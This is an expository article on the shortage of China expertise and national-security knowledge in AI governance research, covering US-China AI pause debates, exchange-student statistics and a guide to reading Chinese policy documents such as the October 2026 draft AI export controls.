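# The Shortage of China Expertise and National-Security Knowledge in AI Governance Research

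## What AI governance research has to know about China and national security

AI governance research is the study of the laws, institutions, agreements and strategies that shape how people build and use advanced AI. Some of it is descriptive, such as work on the political and economic forces that act on AI companies in China, and the rest advises governments, companies or international bodies. Much of this work comes from think tanks such as the Brookings Institution and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, university centres such as Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and independent groups such as the Centre for the Governance of AI. AI companies also publish policy papers, and governments run institutes such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which answers to China's industry ministry. 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, lists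 many of these employers in its guide *China-related AI safety and governance*. It guesses that fewer than 1,000 people work in the field full-time, with under a tenth of them working on coordination between China and the West. Part of the field overlaps with the AI safety community, which is made up of researchers, funders and advocates whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control.

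The leading AI developers are American and their closest rivals are Chinese, so almost any proposal to restrain the American developers raises the question of what the Chinese ones will do. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must therefore be ready to threaten trade restrictions. This advice follows only if the claim about Beijing is right. The Washington think tank IFP wants the US government to use its AI talks with China to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures, which are ways for each side to check that the other keeps an agreement. That assumes that Chinese negotiators have the authority to do the same, and that inspectors or intelligence agencies can do the checking.

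Company papers depend on such claims at least as heavily. In Senate testimony for the AI company Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap with the United States. This may well be true, but Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, and a reader without independent knowledge of Chinese industry can do little to check its claim.

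Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Definitions vary, and the former White House official R. David Edelman said on the podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (Hass 2026) that one could argue a form of AGI already exists. Superintelligence means AI that is far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.

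As of December 2026, the strongest models are American and the best Chinese ones trail them by some months. US export controls, legal limits on sending listed goods, software and know-how abroad, restrict Chinese labs' access to the most advanced AI chips. The two governments compete hard, but at a summit in September they agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

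### One recommendation and the claims beneath it

A common recommendation is that the US should slow AI development only if China does. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported in December that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports a pause provided it is verifiable and includes China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used the same reasoning in September to reject a pause outright: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, a 2026 report from the left-leaning Center for American Progress).

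In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), pacing means giving companies time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators time to confirm it, while training continues. The first two of the plan's three steps, embedding evaluators in companies and then coordinating among companies in democracies, can go ahead without Beijing. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable". The condition about China therefore applies much more strongly to a full pause than to a slower pace, but people who quote it often treat the two as the same.

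With the meaning settled, at least six factual claims remain. A person can accept some of them and reject others.

1. *Chinese developers would carry on if American ones slowed.* This is Bessent's premise, and Bessent offered no evidence for it in the quoted remark. The Center for American Progress sees an opening, because the Party's core interest is to stay in power and an AI system out of control could threaten that. It cites a speech in which Xi Jinping said AI must always remain under human control. The argument about motive is plausible, but it is an inference by outsiders, and one line in a speech will bear several readings. There is also a dispute over whether Chinese leaders are pursuing AGI at all, which would change what "carrying on" amounts to.

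2. *The American lead is too small to spend.* Edelman said the lead could be three months, six or eighteen, depending on whom one asks. In October a Chinese state newspaper put the performance gap at about 3 percent, the lowest on record (China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026)). In November a technology site warned that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind (Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). The two figures need not conflict, since one compares scores and the other compares dates. For this recommendation the dates matter more: a nine-month lead leaves room for an extra half-year of safety testing and a three-month lead does not.

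3. *Chinese progress does not depend on American progress.* White House officials accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If Chinese labs lean on it heavily, a slower American frontier would slow them as well, and the lead would shrink by less than the calendar suggests. How heavily they lean on it is a question about engineering practice inside particular companies.

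4. *There are terms that Beijing would accept.* Amodei's September essay asked for global coordination and also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips to China. China's commerce ministry attacked it, a response that Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, described. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who see containment of China behind both sides of the American debate. Public statements like these show the official line. They are weaker evidence of what officials would settle for in private. A post by the state broadcaster CCTV, which the Center for American Progress discusses at length, was more forthcoming: it proposed to start by separating "a genuine security threat" from mere technological competition.

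5. *Each side could check on the other.* Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, holds that restraint is rational only when each side has enough confidence that the other is constrained too. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, points to the nuclear precedent, where technical tools for verification let rivals cooperate without naive trust. The checks have a price, though. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains a full draft treaty, concedes that verification could leak sensitive information.

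6. *Washington could keep its own side of the bargain.* The CCTV post also demanded that the US first prove its rules work against its own companies. The Center for American Progress replies that this has mostly happened already, and cites a de facto licensing system for frontier models, state investigations of OpenAI and an Illinois law that will require outside audits from 2028. The reply is weaker than it looks, because the licensing system is secret, and a secret system is hard to show to a foreign negotiator as proof of anything.

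All six rest on a judgment that expertise on China cannot supply, which is whether losing the lead would be worse than the dangers of keeping up the pace. The answer depends on how risky the technology is and on what one values, but a researcher who gets the factual claims wrong will be weighing the wrong options.

### The kinds of knowledge involved

"China expertise" and the "national-security knowledge" that AI governance research needs each cover four distinct things. National-security knowledge includes arms control, which means agreed limits between rivals on weapons or military activities.

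| Kind of knowledge | What it lets a researcher do |
|---|---|
| Chinese language | Read laws, speeches and company documents that nobody has translated, and check the translations that exist |
| Chinese policymaking | Tell which body issued a text, whether it binds anyone and who has to carry it out |
| Chinese industry | Estimate what Chinese labs can build with the chips, money and staff they have |
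| Time in the country | Put questions to people directly, and notice where practice departs from the published rule |
| Nuclear strategy | Judge when a threat would deter a rival and when it would provoke one |
| Arms-control practice | Write limits that an inspector could check, and foresee what each side will refuse to show |
| Intelligence | Judge what agencies could detect, how soon and with what certainty |
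| Government procedure | Find the office that has the authority to act, and learn whose consent it needs |

One person seldom has more than a few of these kinds of knowledge, and having one doesn't guarantee having another. For example, the Artificial Intelligence Law (Model Law) is a proposal by a group of scholars, according to *China x AI Reference List*, an annotated guide to the subject (Wagner, Siddiqui, Godek and colleagues, 2025). A second group of scholars has drafted a rival version, and neither text is a government draft. A fluent reader of Chinese who doesn't know how Chinese laws are made could see the title and mistake the Model Law for a bill on its way to a vote.

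The reverse also happens. A specialist in American diplomacy might read only the White House's account of the September summit, which announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Xinhua's list of the same results includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits but does not mention superintelligence. Someone who compares the two will be slower to conclude that Beijing has agreed to negotiate about superintelligence. Even a shared term can mean different things. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has noted that Chinese sources define "loss of control" in many ways, which matters to anyone drafting an agreement to prevent it.

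Knowledge of industry is different again, because much of it concerns quantities of chips and capital. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI capital expenditure in 2025 alone, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*. Such figures are better evidence than any speech of who can train the largest models, but they are little help in judging whether a ministry would accept inspectors in a data centre.

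Wagner and colleagues, who have backgrounds in China studies, warn that a concrete understanding of the subject is hard to reach even for people who speak Chinese and have lived in China for years. They advise readers who have done neither to be slow to form strong views. Gaining China expertise can also make it harder to gain national-security knowledge, since long stays or close contacts in China may make an American security clearance harder to obtain.

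### Who decides in each country

China is run by a party-state, in which Communist Party organs set direction and state organs carry it out. The Politburo, about two dozen senior leaders under Xi Jinping, sits at the top and held a session on AI in April 2025. The State Council, China's cabinet, runs the government under Premier Li Qiang. Under it, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial policy and many technical standards, the Ministry of Science and Technology has supervised research programmes, and the Ministry of Commerce handles trade and responds to American export controls. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates generative AI, is both a state regulator and the office of a Party commission. Provinces and cities have their own money and plans, and Beijing's municipal government has made its own push for general AI. The companies include large firms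 such as Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei and younger ones such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and they compete fiercely with one another. Wagner and colleagues urge caution with sentences like "China does X", because the party-state is a collection of bodies and people with differing plans.

Authority in the United States is also scattered. The president and the White House staff set policy, with the Office of Science and Technology Policy advising on AI. The Commerce Department writes and enforces export controls. The State Department normally leads on treaties, but the administration chose the Treasury Secretary to lead the AI talks planned for September 2026. The Senate must consent to any treaty by a two-thirds vote. The intelligence community, a group of 18 government agencies that collect and analyse secret and public information, would have to supply much of the evidence on whether a rival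 was cheating on an agreement. Congress controls budgets and can legislate, and states such as Illinois also pass AI laws. The frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are private companies that hold most of the technical knowledge. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter urging the US government to back international efforts to pace automated AI development, which their employers could not bring about alone.

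## How large the shortage is and how to estimate it

The best-documented part of the shortage is the fall in the number of Americans studying in China. According to the US-China Education Trust's *America's China Talent Challenge* (2026), fewer than 2,000 a year now study there, most of them on short undergraduate programmes, down from about 11,000 in 2019. The Trust, a Washington nonprofit that promotes educational exchange, fears "a critical shortage of grounded China expertise within a decade" if the trend continues, as today's specialists retire and nobody replaces them.

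The student figures come from Open Doors, an annual survey of international education. The Trust relied on conversations for nearly everything else. Its working group of eight academics, exchange professionals and former officials consulted more than 50 organisations and individuals between September 2025 and January 2026, including universities, the FBI, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, American companies and China's Ministry of Education. Most of the members travelled to Beijing in December. Such conversations are a good way to learn why students stay away, but they can't establish how many specialists are missing, because the group didn't count the specialists or the posts that need them. The group also considered only the social sciences and humanities, which excludes people such as engineers who know Chinese chip firms, and its list of organisations includes no AI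 company.

The yearly counts in Open Doors' *Country and Area Facts and Figures 2025* (2026) show a collapse and then a partial recovery, which can't be seen from the Trust's two end points alone.

| Academic year | Americans studying in China for credit |
|---|---|
| 2017/18 | 11,613 |
| 2018/19 | 11,639 |
| 2019/20 | 2,481 |
| 2020/21 | 382 |
| 2021/22 | 211 |
| 2022/23 | 469 |
| 2023/24 | 1,749 |

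The number was flat before the pandemic, fell by 98 percent in three years and then almost quadrupled in the last year shown. "If this trend continues" is ambiguous because the number has fallen since 2019 but risen steeply since 2022. The 2023/24 figure is also getting old. The Institute of International Education (IIE), which publishes the survey, has a newer edition covering 2024/25. Its summary, *U.S. Colleges and Universities Host 1.1M International Students* (2026), lists Taiwan among the destinations at a record high. It would be better to check the mainland figure in that edition before repeating "fewer than 2,000".

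Other counts differ. The American ambassador put the number at 350 for 2022–23 and about 800 for 2023–24, according to the American Chamber of Commerce in China (AmCham China, 2024). China-US Focus, a website on US-China relations, gave 1,200 around the time of the May 2026 summit in Beijing. Part of the difference may come from definitions. Open Doors includes anyone who earned academic credit during the year, even on a summer course, whereas the ambassador spoke of students actively enrolled. Baselines vary too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *America Is Losing the Ability to Train Tomorrow’s China Experts* (2026) compares about 2,000 students now with 15,000 a decade ago. By any of these figures, the number has fallen by more than 80 percent.

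The number of specialists may not fall as much as the number of students. Most of the 11,000 who went in 2019 were never going to work on China, and the specialists now in mid-career trained long before the pandemic. The gap will appear first among people in their twenties and early thirties, and its size depends on whether the casual students or the serious ones stopped going. The Trust says postgraduates have dwindled to an even smaller fraction, but it gives no number.

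### Money, access and the September summit

The loss of American funding probably hurts serious students most, because a doctoral student who wants a year of fieldwork often can't do it without a Fulbright, while an undergraduate can take a summer course without one. The US government suspended the Fulbright exchange in China in 2020, partly over the risk that China might detain participants, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Also suspended for mainland China are the State Department's Critical Language Scholarship and the Boren Awards, which fund language study in return for a period of national-security work for the government. Chinese government scholarships exist, but the US-China Education Trust found many students reluctant to take them.

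American universities have also cut back on area studies, the study of a place through its language, history and society. The federal government began building up university centres and language fellowships in this field in the 1950s, and the Council on Foreign Relations article describes them as "gutted" by cuts at the Department of Education. The Trust also reports a sharp fall in federal money but gives no dollar figure, so it is hard to judge how deep the cuts went. Some states have passed laws restricting dealings with China. Public universities there have cancelled study trips, and some have banned orders of books and datasets from China, which researchers routinely use to study Chinese AI companies. The University of North Carolina ended its study-abroad programme in China shortly before the September summit.

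Researchers who do get to China find less that they can use. In *Researching China in Hard Times*, Truex looks back at a 2018 survey that he and Sheena Greitens ran of 562 social scientists who study the country. About 9 percent said the authorities had "invited them to tea", a euphemism for informal questioning, in the previous ten years. Among those who work in archives, 26 percent had had trouble with access, and 5 percent of researchers had had difficulty getting a visa. These rates probably understate the problem today. Truex doubts that they still hold, and the survey missed anyone who had already given up studying China. Since the survey, the Chinese government has restricted foreigners' access to academic journals and even to basic statistics. People can decline an interview simply because the researcher has a Western affiliation, and a dissertation that would once have drawn on a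 hundred interviews with officials may now draw on a couple of dozen. Journals and interviews matter more than archives for research on AI governance, because the events are too recent for many of the documents to have been archived.

Academic travel to China also carries some danger. In September 2026 the State Department listed two American academics as wrongfully detained after travelling to China for academic purposes, and the Trust mentions exit bans, which the authorities use to stop foreigners from leaving. Both the Trust and the Council on Foreign Relations article stress that such cases are rare. Two among several thousand students and scholars is a low rate, but the typical student is on a short undergraduate course, so the rate is a poor guide to the risk for someone who interviews chip engineers about export controls.

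Just before the September summit, Rosie Levine and Rush Doshi proposed in the Council on Foreign Relations article that Trump and Xi include Fulbright, Boren and similar programmes in the summit's results. They argued that Xi's public support would give participants some protection from China's security services. Their precedent was the exchange board that the United States set up in 1968, which sent American scholars to the Soviet Union during the Cold War.

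At the summit, Xi invited 100,000 young Americans to China over the next five years (Business Standard, *Xi Jinping invites 100,000 young Americans for exchanges, study in China*, 2026). *Trump and Xi conclude Washington visit that was short on substance* (Rao, 2026) lists a promise of more student visas among the modest results. The invitation is a Chinese scheme and does not reopen any of the American programmes. *Visit charts path to more stability in ties* (China Daily, 2026) does not include a Fulbright restart among the results it leads with, which range from tariff cuts to giant pandas. A restart would appear in the American programmes' current calls for applications, so these are worth checking before writing that the programmes are still suspended.

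Visits made at China's invitation are also a poor guide to how many specialists there will be. *Xi extends invitation to 100,000 young Americans* (China Daily, 2026) reports that an earlier target of 50,000 young visitors, set in 2023, was met by May 2026, two and a half years early. That is far more than the 1,749 students in Open Doors, but the trips have mostly been introductory visits of one to three weeks for high-school and college students. The US-China Education Trust expects them to have no direct effect on the supply of specialists in the short or medium term. Denis Simon of the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, asked China Daily's readers to imagine 100,000 Americans who had spent "substantial time" in China, but few of the new visitors will have done so if their trips resemble the earlier ones.

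### Counting specialists in AI governance

National student numbers are a weak guide to the shortage in such a small field. 80,000 Hours' careers guide *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, written around 2018 and later edited, is more relevant. It describes hiring in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and overlaps with the AI safety community. According to the guide, organisations in the movement "struggle to find people" who know both the movement's ideas and China. Its rough guess was that the movement needed at least ten people with three or more years of relevant study or residence in China, about four of them working on AI.

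This is a careers adviser's testimony, not backed by a list of vacancies. It also describes a shortage of people who combine China expertise with connections and trust within effective altruism. A person with a doctorate in Chinese politics but no ties to the movement would not have met the need as 80,000 Hours defined it, so some of the scarcity may come from where these organisations look for people.

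80,000 Hours' figures are guesses, and they don't show how many people in AI governance can read a Chinese document. A proper count is feasible because many of the organisations publish staff lists. The first step is to define the population, for example all research staff at organisations that published three or more AI governance papers in the past year. Each of the four kinds of China expertise then needs a test that an outsider could apply. For language, it might be a published work that cites untranslated Chinese sources, and for time in the country, a year or more of residence. Two people would read the staff biographies independently and compare results. Because biographies leave things out, they would also ask a random sample of the staff whose biographies show no China expertise whether they have any.

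The following example does this for language alone. Every value in it is invented.

| Input | Invented value | Where a real value would come from |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff at 40 organisations | 600 | Staff pages |
| Staff whose biographies show that they read Chinese | 30 | Staff pages |
| Replies from a random sample of the other 570 | 60 | Email survey |
| People among those 60 who read Chinese | 3 | Email survey |
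| Papers a year whose main advice depends on a claim about China | 150 | Random sample of publications |
| Time that each such paper needs from a reader of Chinese | 3 weeks | Interviews with authors and reviewers |

Three out of 60 is 5 percent, and 5 percent of 570 is about 29, so the estimate is 59 people who read Chinese. Because the sample is small, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share runs from about 1 to 14 percent, which puts the total between 36 and 109. Reading 150 papers at three weeks each would take 450 weeks, or ten full-time people working 45 weeks a year. If the 59 readers can each spare a tenth of their time for such papers, they supply the equivalent of about six full-time people, and the field is four short. If they can spare a fifth, there is no shortage. The result depends as much on how people spend their time as on how many of them there are, so the survey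 should include a question about time too. Each of the other kinds of China expertise needs its own count.

Job advertisements and fellowship cohorts would provide further evidence. Researchers could record whether an advertisement asks for Mandarin, how long it stays up and whether it reappears. For fellowships, they could record what share of applicants and what share of fellows have a background in China. A repeated advertisement is weak evidence of a shortage on its own, since low pay would also make a job hard to fill.

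Arms-control experience is easier to count than intelligence experience, because it mostly comes from jobs that people list, such as a seat on a treaty delegation, a spell as an inspector, or years in a foreign ministry's arms-control office. Former intelligence officers may not be free to describe what they did, so biographies would understate their experience by an unknown amount, and a survey would only partly correct that. In both cases, a count limited to AI governance organisations would miss people who could review a paper without joining the staff. The US-China Education Trust's working group includes two such people. Mark Lambert was the State Department's China coordinator and had earlier been a weapons inspector in Iraq, and Dennis Wilder was a deputy assistant director at the CIA for East Asia and the Pacific.

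### Scarce people or scarce jobs

The field may be short of jobs rather than people, though the sources on student numbers mostly assume the reverse. Chen (2026), writing in the South China Morning Post, names both geopolitical friction and "a lack of career paths" as causes of the shrinking supply. If jobs are scarce, students are sensibly avoiding the field, and a new scholarship would mainly produce more people who can't find work.

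Evidence from government suggests the opposite. Agencies that rely on people with experience in China told the US-China Education Trust that recruiting the best candidates had become harder, in part because applicants fear that studying there will keep them from holding a security clearance. Truex describes a growing number of "China experts" in the United States who have never been to China and know no Mandarin, yet are increasingly active in policy circles. This fits neither account well. Where such people hold the posts, the posts exist and trained candidates may too, but employers either don't ask for the training or can't tell who has it.

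The fall in the number of Americans studying in China seems unlikely to explain the shortage in AI governance. 80,000 Hours thought about four AI specialists would be enough for its purposes, which is one in every 440 of the Americans who studied in China in 2023/24, when numbers were very low. The specialists also don't have to be American. IIE counted 254,458 Chinese students in the United States in 2025/26, of whom 114,043 were in graduate programmes. Most of them don't study policy, and many government posts are closed to them, but universities and think tanks can often hire them. The ability to read Chinese is thus fairly common in the American labour market. AI governance more likely lacks people who combine it with knowledge of Chinese policymaking and of AI, or posts that would attract them. The drop in American students matters more to federal agencies, which mostly have to hire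 citizens.

Several of the sources benefit if readers believe there is a shortage. The Trust works through exchanges and recommends more federal money for them, and the US Embassy in Beijing paid for the Trust's report. Levine, who co-wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article, is the Trust's executive director and organised that report, so the two should count as roughly one source. 80,000 Hours steers people into the careers it describes, Truex is defending a discipline, and the Chinese state owns China Daily. The student counts are fairly safe from this bias because Open Doors collected them for every destination, not to make a case about China. The forecast of a shortage within a decade is much less safe from it. The Trust's assurance that incidents in China are extremely rare also calls for some caution, because an organisation that promotes study there has a reason to play down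 the danger.

An employer or funder can often tell from its own records whether qualified people or jobs are scarce. When people are scarce, a permanent post at a good salary draws few qualified applicants and stays open for months, or goes to someone without the skill. When jobs are scarce, many qualified people apply for each post and those who miss out leave the field. A shortage of jobs can also lead to a shortage of people, because students who see no posts today choose another subject and are not there to apply when a funder creates posts five years later. A funder with many good applicants and no posts for them should fund salaries before training.

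## Reading a Chinese policy document

A competent reader of a Chinese policy document first checks who issued it and that body's rank, then identifies the type of document and finds the original text. Next, the reader compares the wording with earlier documents, checks who must carry out the policy and how it will be funded, and looks up how Chinese commentators have interpreted it. Each step helps prevent a particular mistake, and the whole process takes hours for a short document.

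### Issuer, rank and type

Below the Party leadership and the State Council, the ministries rank equally, and none can give another an order. Joint signatures matter because they show that several agencies have agreed. *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, from Geopolitechs, describes trial measures on ethics reviews of AI research that the industry ministry issued with nine other agencies, so ten bodies had agreed on one text. A document from a single ministry may have little authority over the rest of the government, and people who don't check who issued it end up reporting one ministry's position as China's decision.

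The type of document determines whether anyone has to obey it.

| Type | Who issues it | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law (法律) | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding, and outranks everything below | Foreign Trade Law |
| Administrative regulation (行政法规) | State Council | Binding nationwide | Regulations on technology imports and exports |
| Departmental rule (部门规章), often titled "measures" | One or more ministries | Binding within the ministries' remit | 2023 interim measures on generative AI |
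| Draft for comment (征求意见稿) | The body drafting the rule | None until the final version takes effect | October 2026 additions to the export catalogue |
| Plan (规划) or opinions (意见) | Party centre, State Council, ministries or local governments | Sets goals for officials, with few duties for companies | 2017 national AI plan |
| Standard (标准) | Standards bodies | Mandatory or recommended, according to its code | 2025 requirements for generative AI services |
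| Speech or readout | A leader's office or state media | No legal force, but officials take direction from it | April 2023 Politburo readout |

English titles hide these differences in legal force. In one paragraph on recent rules, the legal publisher Conventus Law lists a draft Anti-Cyberbullying Law, Interim Measures on human-like AI services, a Regulation on network data and an AI Safety Governance Framework. The draft law sounds the most authoritative but is not yet binding. The Interim Measures are binding, since "interim" (暂行) and "trial" (试行) mean only that the issuer expects to revise the text. The Regulation outranks the Measures, and the Framework is guidance.

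High rank doesn't guarantee much content either. The amended Cybersecurity Law has a new Article 20 on AI, which requires the state to support innovation and strengthen oversight. It creates no detailed duties for companies, as Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* points out. Anyone who wants to know what a Chinese developer must do will learn more from the lower-ranking measures and standards.

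### Wording, history and money

Researchers need to read the original Chinese text because the official English version sometimes differs from it in meaning. News reports also tend to blur the differences between verbs, which carry much of the legal content, and a summary that translates them all as "will" makes a proposal look like a rule. 应当 means that an action is required and 不得 that it is prohibited, while 鼓励 ("encourage") and 探索 ("explore") impose no duty. 拟 means that the issuer is only proposing to act.

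Comparing a document with earlier ones shows what is new. Geopolitechs traces the ethics measures of April 2026, which may look like a sudden turn, to a set of opinions from 2022 and trial measures from 2023. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment (2023) has a more thorough method. He breaks a regulation down into its terms, concepts and specific requirements, then traces each to the academics, officials or journalists who introduced it. Without such a comparison, a reader may report a phrase that officials have used for years as a change of policy, or fail to notice that a familiar phrase is missing.

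Readers can easily mistake a plan's target for something that will happen. Many Chinese plans name a lead department (牵头单位) for each task. If a task has no lead department, budget or deadline, local officials can safely neglect it in favour of tasks on which their superiors will judge them. Cities and provinces often pay for what Beijing announces, so the money may not come from the body that issued the plan.

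Commentary comes last because readers can judge it better once they have read the document. Ministries often publish answers to reporters' questions alongside a new rule, and these can be more specific than the rule. Chinese lawyers write for clients who have to comply, so they concentrate on what will be enforced. Press coverage varies more in quality, and Chinese headlines can be as misleading as English ones.

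### 通用人工智能: AGI or general-purpose AI

人工智能 means "artificial intelligence", and 通用 means "general", "universal" or "for common use". Chinese computer scientists use 通用人工智能 as the standard translation of "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as today's chatbots, which handle many kinds of task without matching people on most of them.

The ambiguity matters most in the readout of a 28 April 2023 meeting at which the Politburo called on officials to "attach importance to the development of 通用人工智能", foster an environment for innovation and guard against risks. If the term means AGI, China's top leaders endorsed building human-level AI less than six months after ChatGPT's release. If it means general-purpose AI, they told officials to support the industry that makes large language models.

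The second reading fits the context better. The meeting was about the economy, and the preceding sentence in the readout is about electric vehicles, charging points and the power grid. In May 2023 Beijing's municipal government issued measures to promote 通用人工智能. One heading refers to "large models and other" such technologies, which suggests that officials in the capital counted existing large models as examples. Sihao Huang, a policy researcher who was in Beijing that year, told 80,000 Hours that many policymakers there were "scrambling to react" to ChatGPT.

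Some evidence supports the stronger reading. Zhu Songchun, who directs a Beijing institute with 通用人工智能 in its name, certainly means AGI by the term. In March 2023 he urged the government to give AGI the priority it once gave nuclear weapons and satellites. Some officials who drafted the readout may have had his proposal in mind. But the readout doesn't define the term, and one sentence in a document about the economy doesn't establish that the Politburo had adopted his goal. A careful author would write "general AI", give the Chinese term beside it and say that the meaning is disputed.

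### 安全: safety or security

The Chinese word 安全 covers both safety (protection from accidents and unintended harm) and security (protection from hostile people), which English usually separates. Food safety is 食品安全 and national security is 国家安全, so a translator has to choose the English word from context, and sometimes the author means both.

China's 2025 national standard for generative AI services, 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求, is mostly about content, though a reader from the AI safety community may expect an "AI safety" standard to include tests for deception or loss of human control. It lists five groups of risk in training data and outputs. The first is content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to overthrow the state, and the others include discrimination and infringement of people's rights. The standard's code marks it as recommended, but companies can't treat its requirements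 as optional because regulators use them when deciding whether a chatbot may open to the public.

Always translating 安全 as "security" leads to the opposite mistake of assuming that Chinese "AI safety" always means censorship or state security. The first AI Safety Governance Framework, which a Chinese cybersecurity standards committee published in 2024, includes the risk that AI might escape human control. When the Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) answered questions about its draft export controls in October 2026, it said it wanted AI to be 安全可控 ("safe" or "secure", and controllable). Its example was software that writes malicious code and could attack critical infrastructure, which is a security concern. The same answer also says that AI must always remain under human control, which is closer to safety. Readers can therefore identify a document's subject much more reliably from the risks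 it lists than from the word in its title.

### The October 2026 draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Fortune ran a report titled *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026), while the state newspaper China Daily ran *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026). A reader of the Fortune headline would conclude that the controls were already in force, and might well assume that foreigners were about to lose access to Chinese models and that Chinese labs would stop releasing them openly. The China Daily headline suggests little more than an administrative update.

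The original is Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026), from the commerce ministry's Bureau of Security and Control (安全与管制局). In the bureau's name, 安全 can only sensibly mean security. Both ministries signed the announcement, citing the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on technology imports and exports. They also said they were acting "with approval" (经批准), which implies that a higher body gave approval, though they didn't name it.

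The announcement contains a proposal and an order, which the reader can tell apart by their verbs. The ministries proposed (拟) to revise the catalogue and invited comments until 15 November, so the export controls were not yet in force on the day of the headlines. But they also said that exporters of the listed technologies must (应当) register before each export, starting immediately and continuing until the final catalogue takes effect. Fortune's "implements" was therefore wrong about the controls, although the registration requirement did take effect that day.

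Under the interim registration requirement, companies must register when they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under foreign ownership or control in a way that also transfers the technology. They must also register exports that had begun but were not complete. On the form, they must give the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected value. Some English-language coverage got this right. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) reported the next day that the requirement took effect immediately, even for ongoing exports.

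The ministry's answers to reporters explain online access more clearly than the announcement does. Once the catalogue is in force, foreigners could still use even a restricted model through an app, a website, a subscription service or a programming interface (API), because the technology would stay in China. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export and need a licence, so a foreign bank would need one to run an unreleased model on its own machines. The licence would be automatic in lower-risk cases, such as a company's own overseas cloud.

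The draft does not cover technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. Future open-source releases of restricted AI technology would get automatic licences, which the ministry describes as practically immediate. But these licences would give officials a record of each release and a procedure they could tighten later. No licence is available for prohibited technologies, including for open-source release.

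The thresholds are in an annex to the announcement, in a file format used by the Chinese office software WPS, so anyone who machine-translates only the web page will miss them. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a commentary by Rong (荣, 2026), describes them. The draft would restrict the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests: at least 10²⁶ computing operations, at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or a place in the world's top ten. It would also restrict models trained on "important data" and prohibit those trained on "core data", which are legal categories for information that matters to the state. The parameter threshold is written in Chinese as 20000亿, where 亿 means 100 million, so a reader who is careless with Chinese units can easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

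Rong applies the tests to specific models, showing how much the exemptions matter. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max exceed 2 trillion parameters, but their open versions are exempt from the controls because they are already public. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters and qualifies through its ranking, but it is exempt for the same reason. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds 2 trillion parameters but is closed, so the draft would restrict it, though foreigners could still use it online.

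The headline of Rong's article means roughly "No getting away now: China's 'AI ban' shakes the world", but Rong explains in the text that ordinary users are unaffected. Caixin (财新网), *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), put both open-source exemptions in the summary directly under its headline. Rong also recounts how the AI start-up Manus developed its product in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta, until Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026. That case helps explain why a list about technology licences includes a registration rule on changes of control.

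The ministries included recommendation algorithms in the catalogue in 2020, while Washington was pressing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app. Georgetown's translation, CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]*, notes that the 2025 revision added battery manufacturing, and interprets this as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in the field. The draft resembles an American rule of January 2025, since withdrawn, which controlled the export of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and exempted open ones. The commerce ministry says it consulted international practice, which may have included this rule.

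According to *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV reported within a week that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered. The post said they had "obtained" rights to open-source their models and license them overseas, which sounds more like permission than the filing of information that the announcement describes. If officials can withhold those rights, the interim system is already a form of licensing. One post from a state-linked account can't settle the point, and a company that has been through the process would be the best person to ask. The comment period is over, so anyone citing the draft should also check for a final catalogue.

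### How much official language reveals

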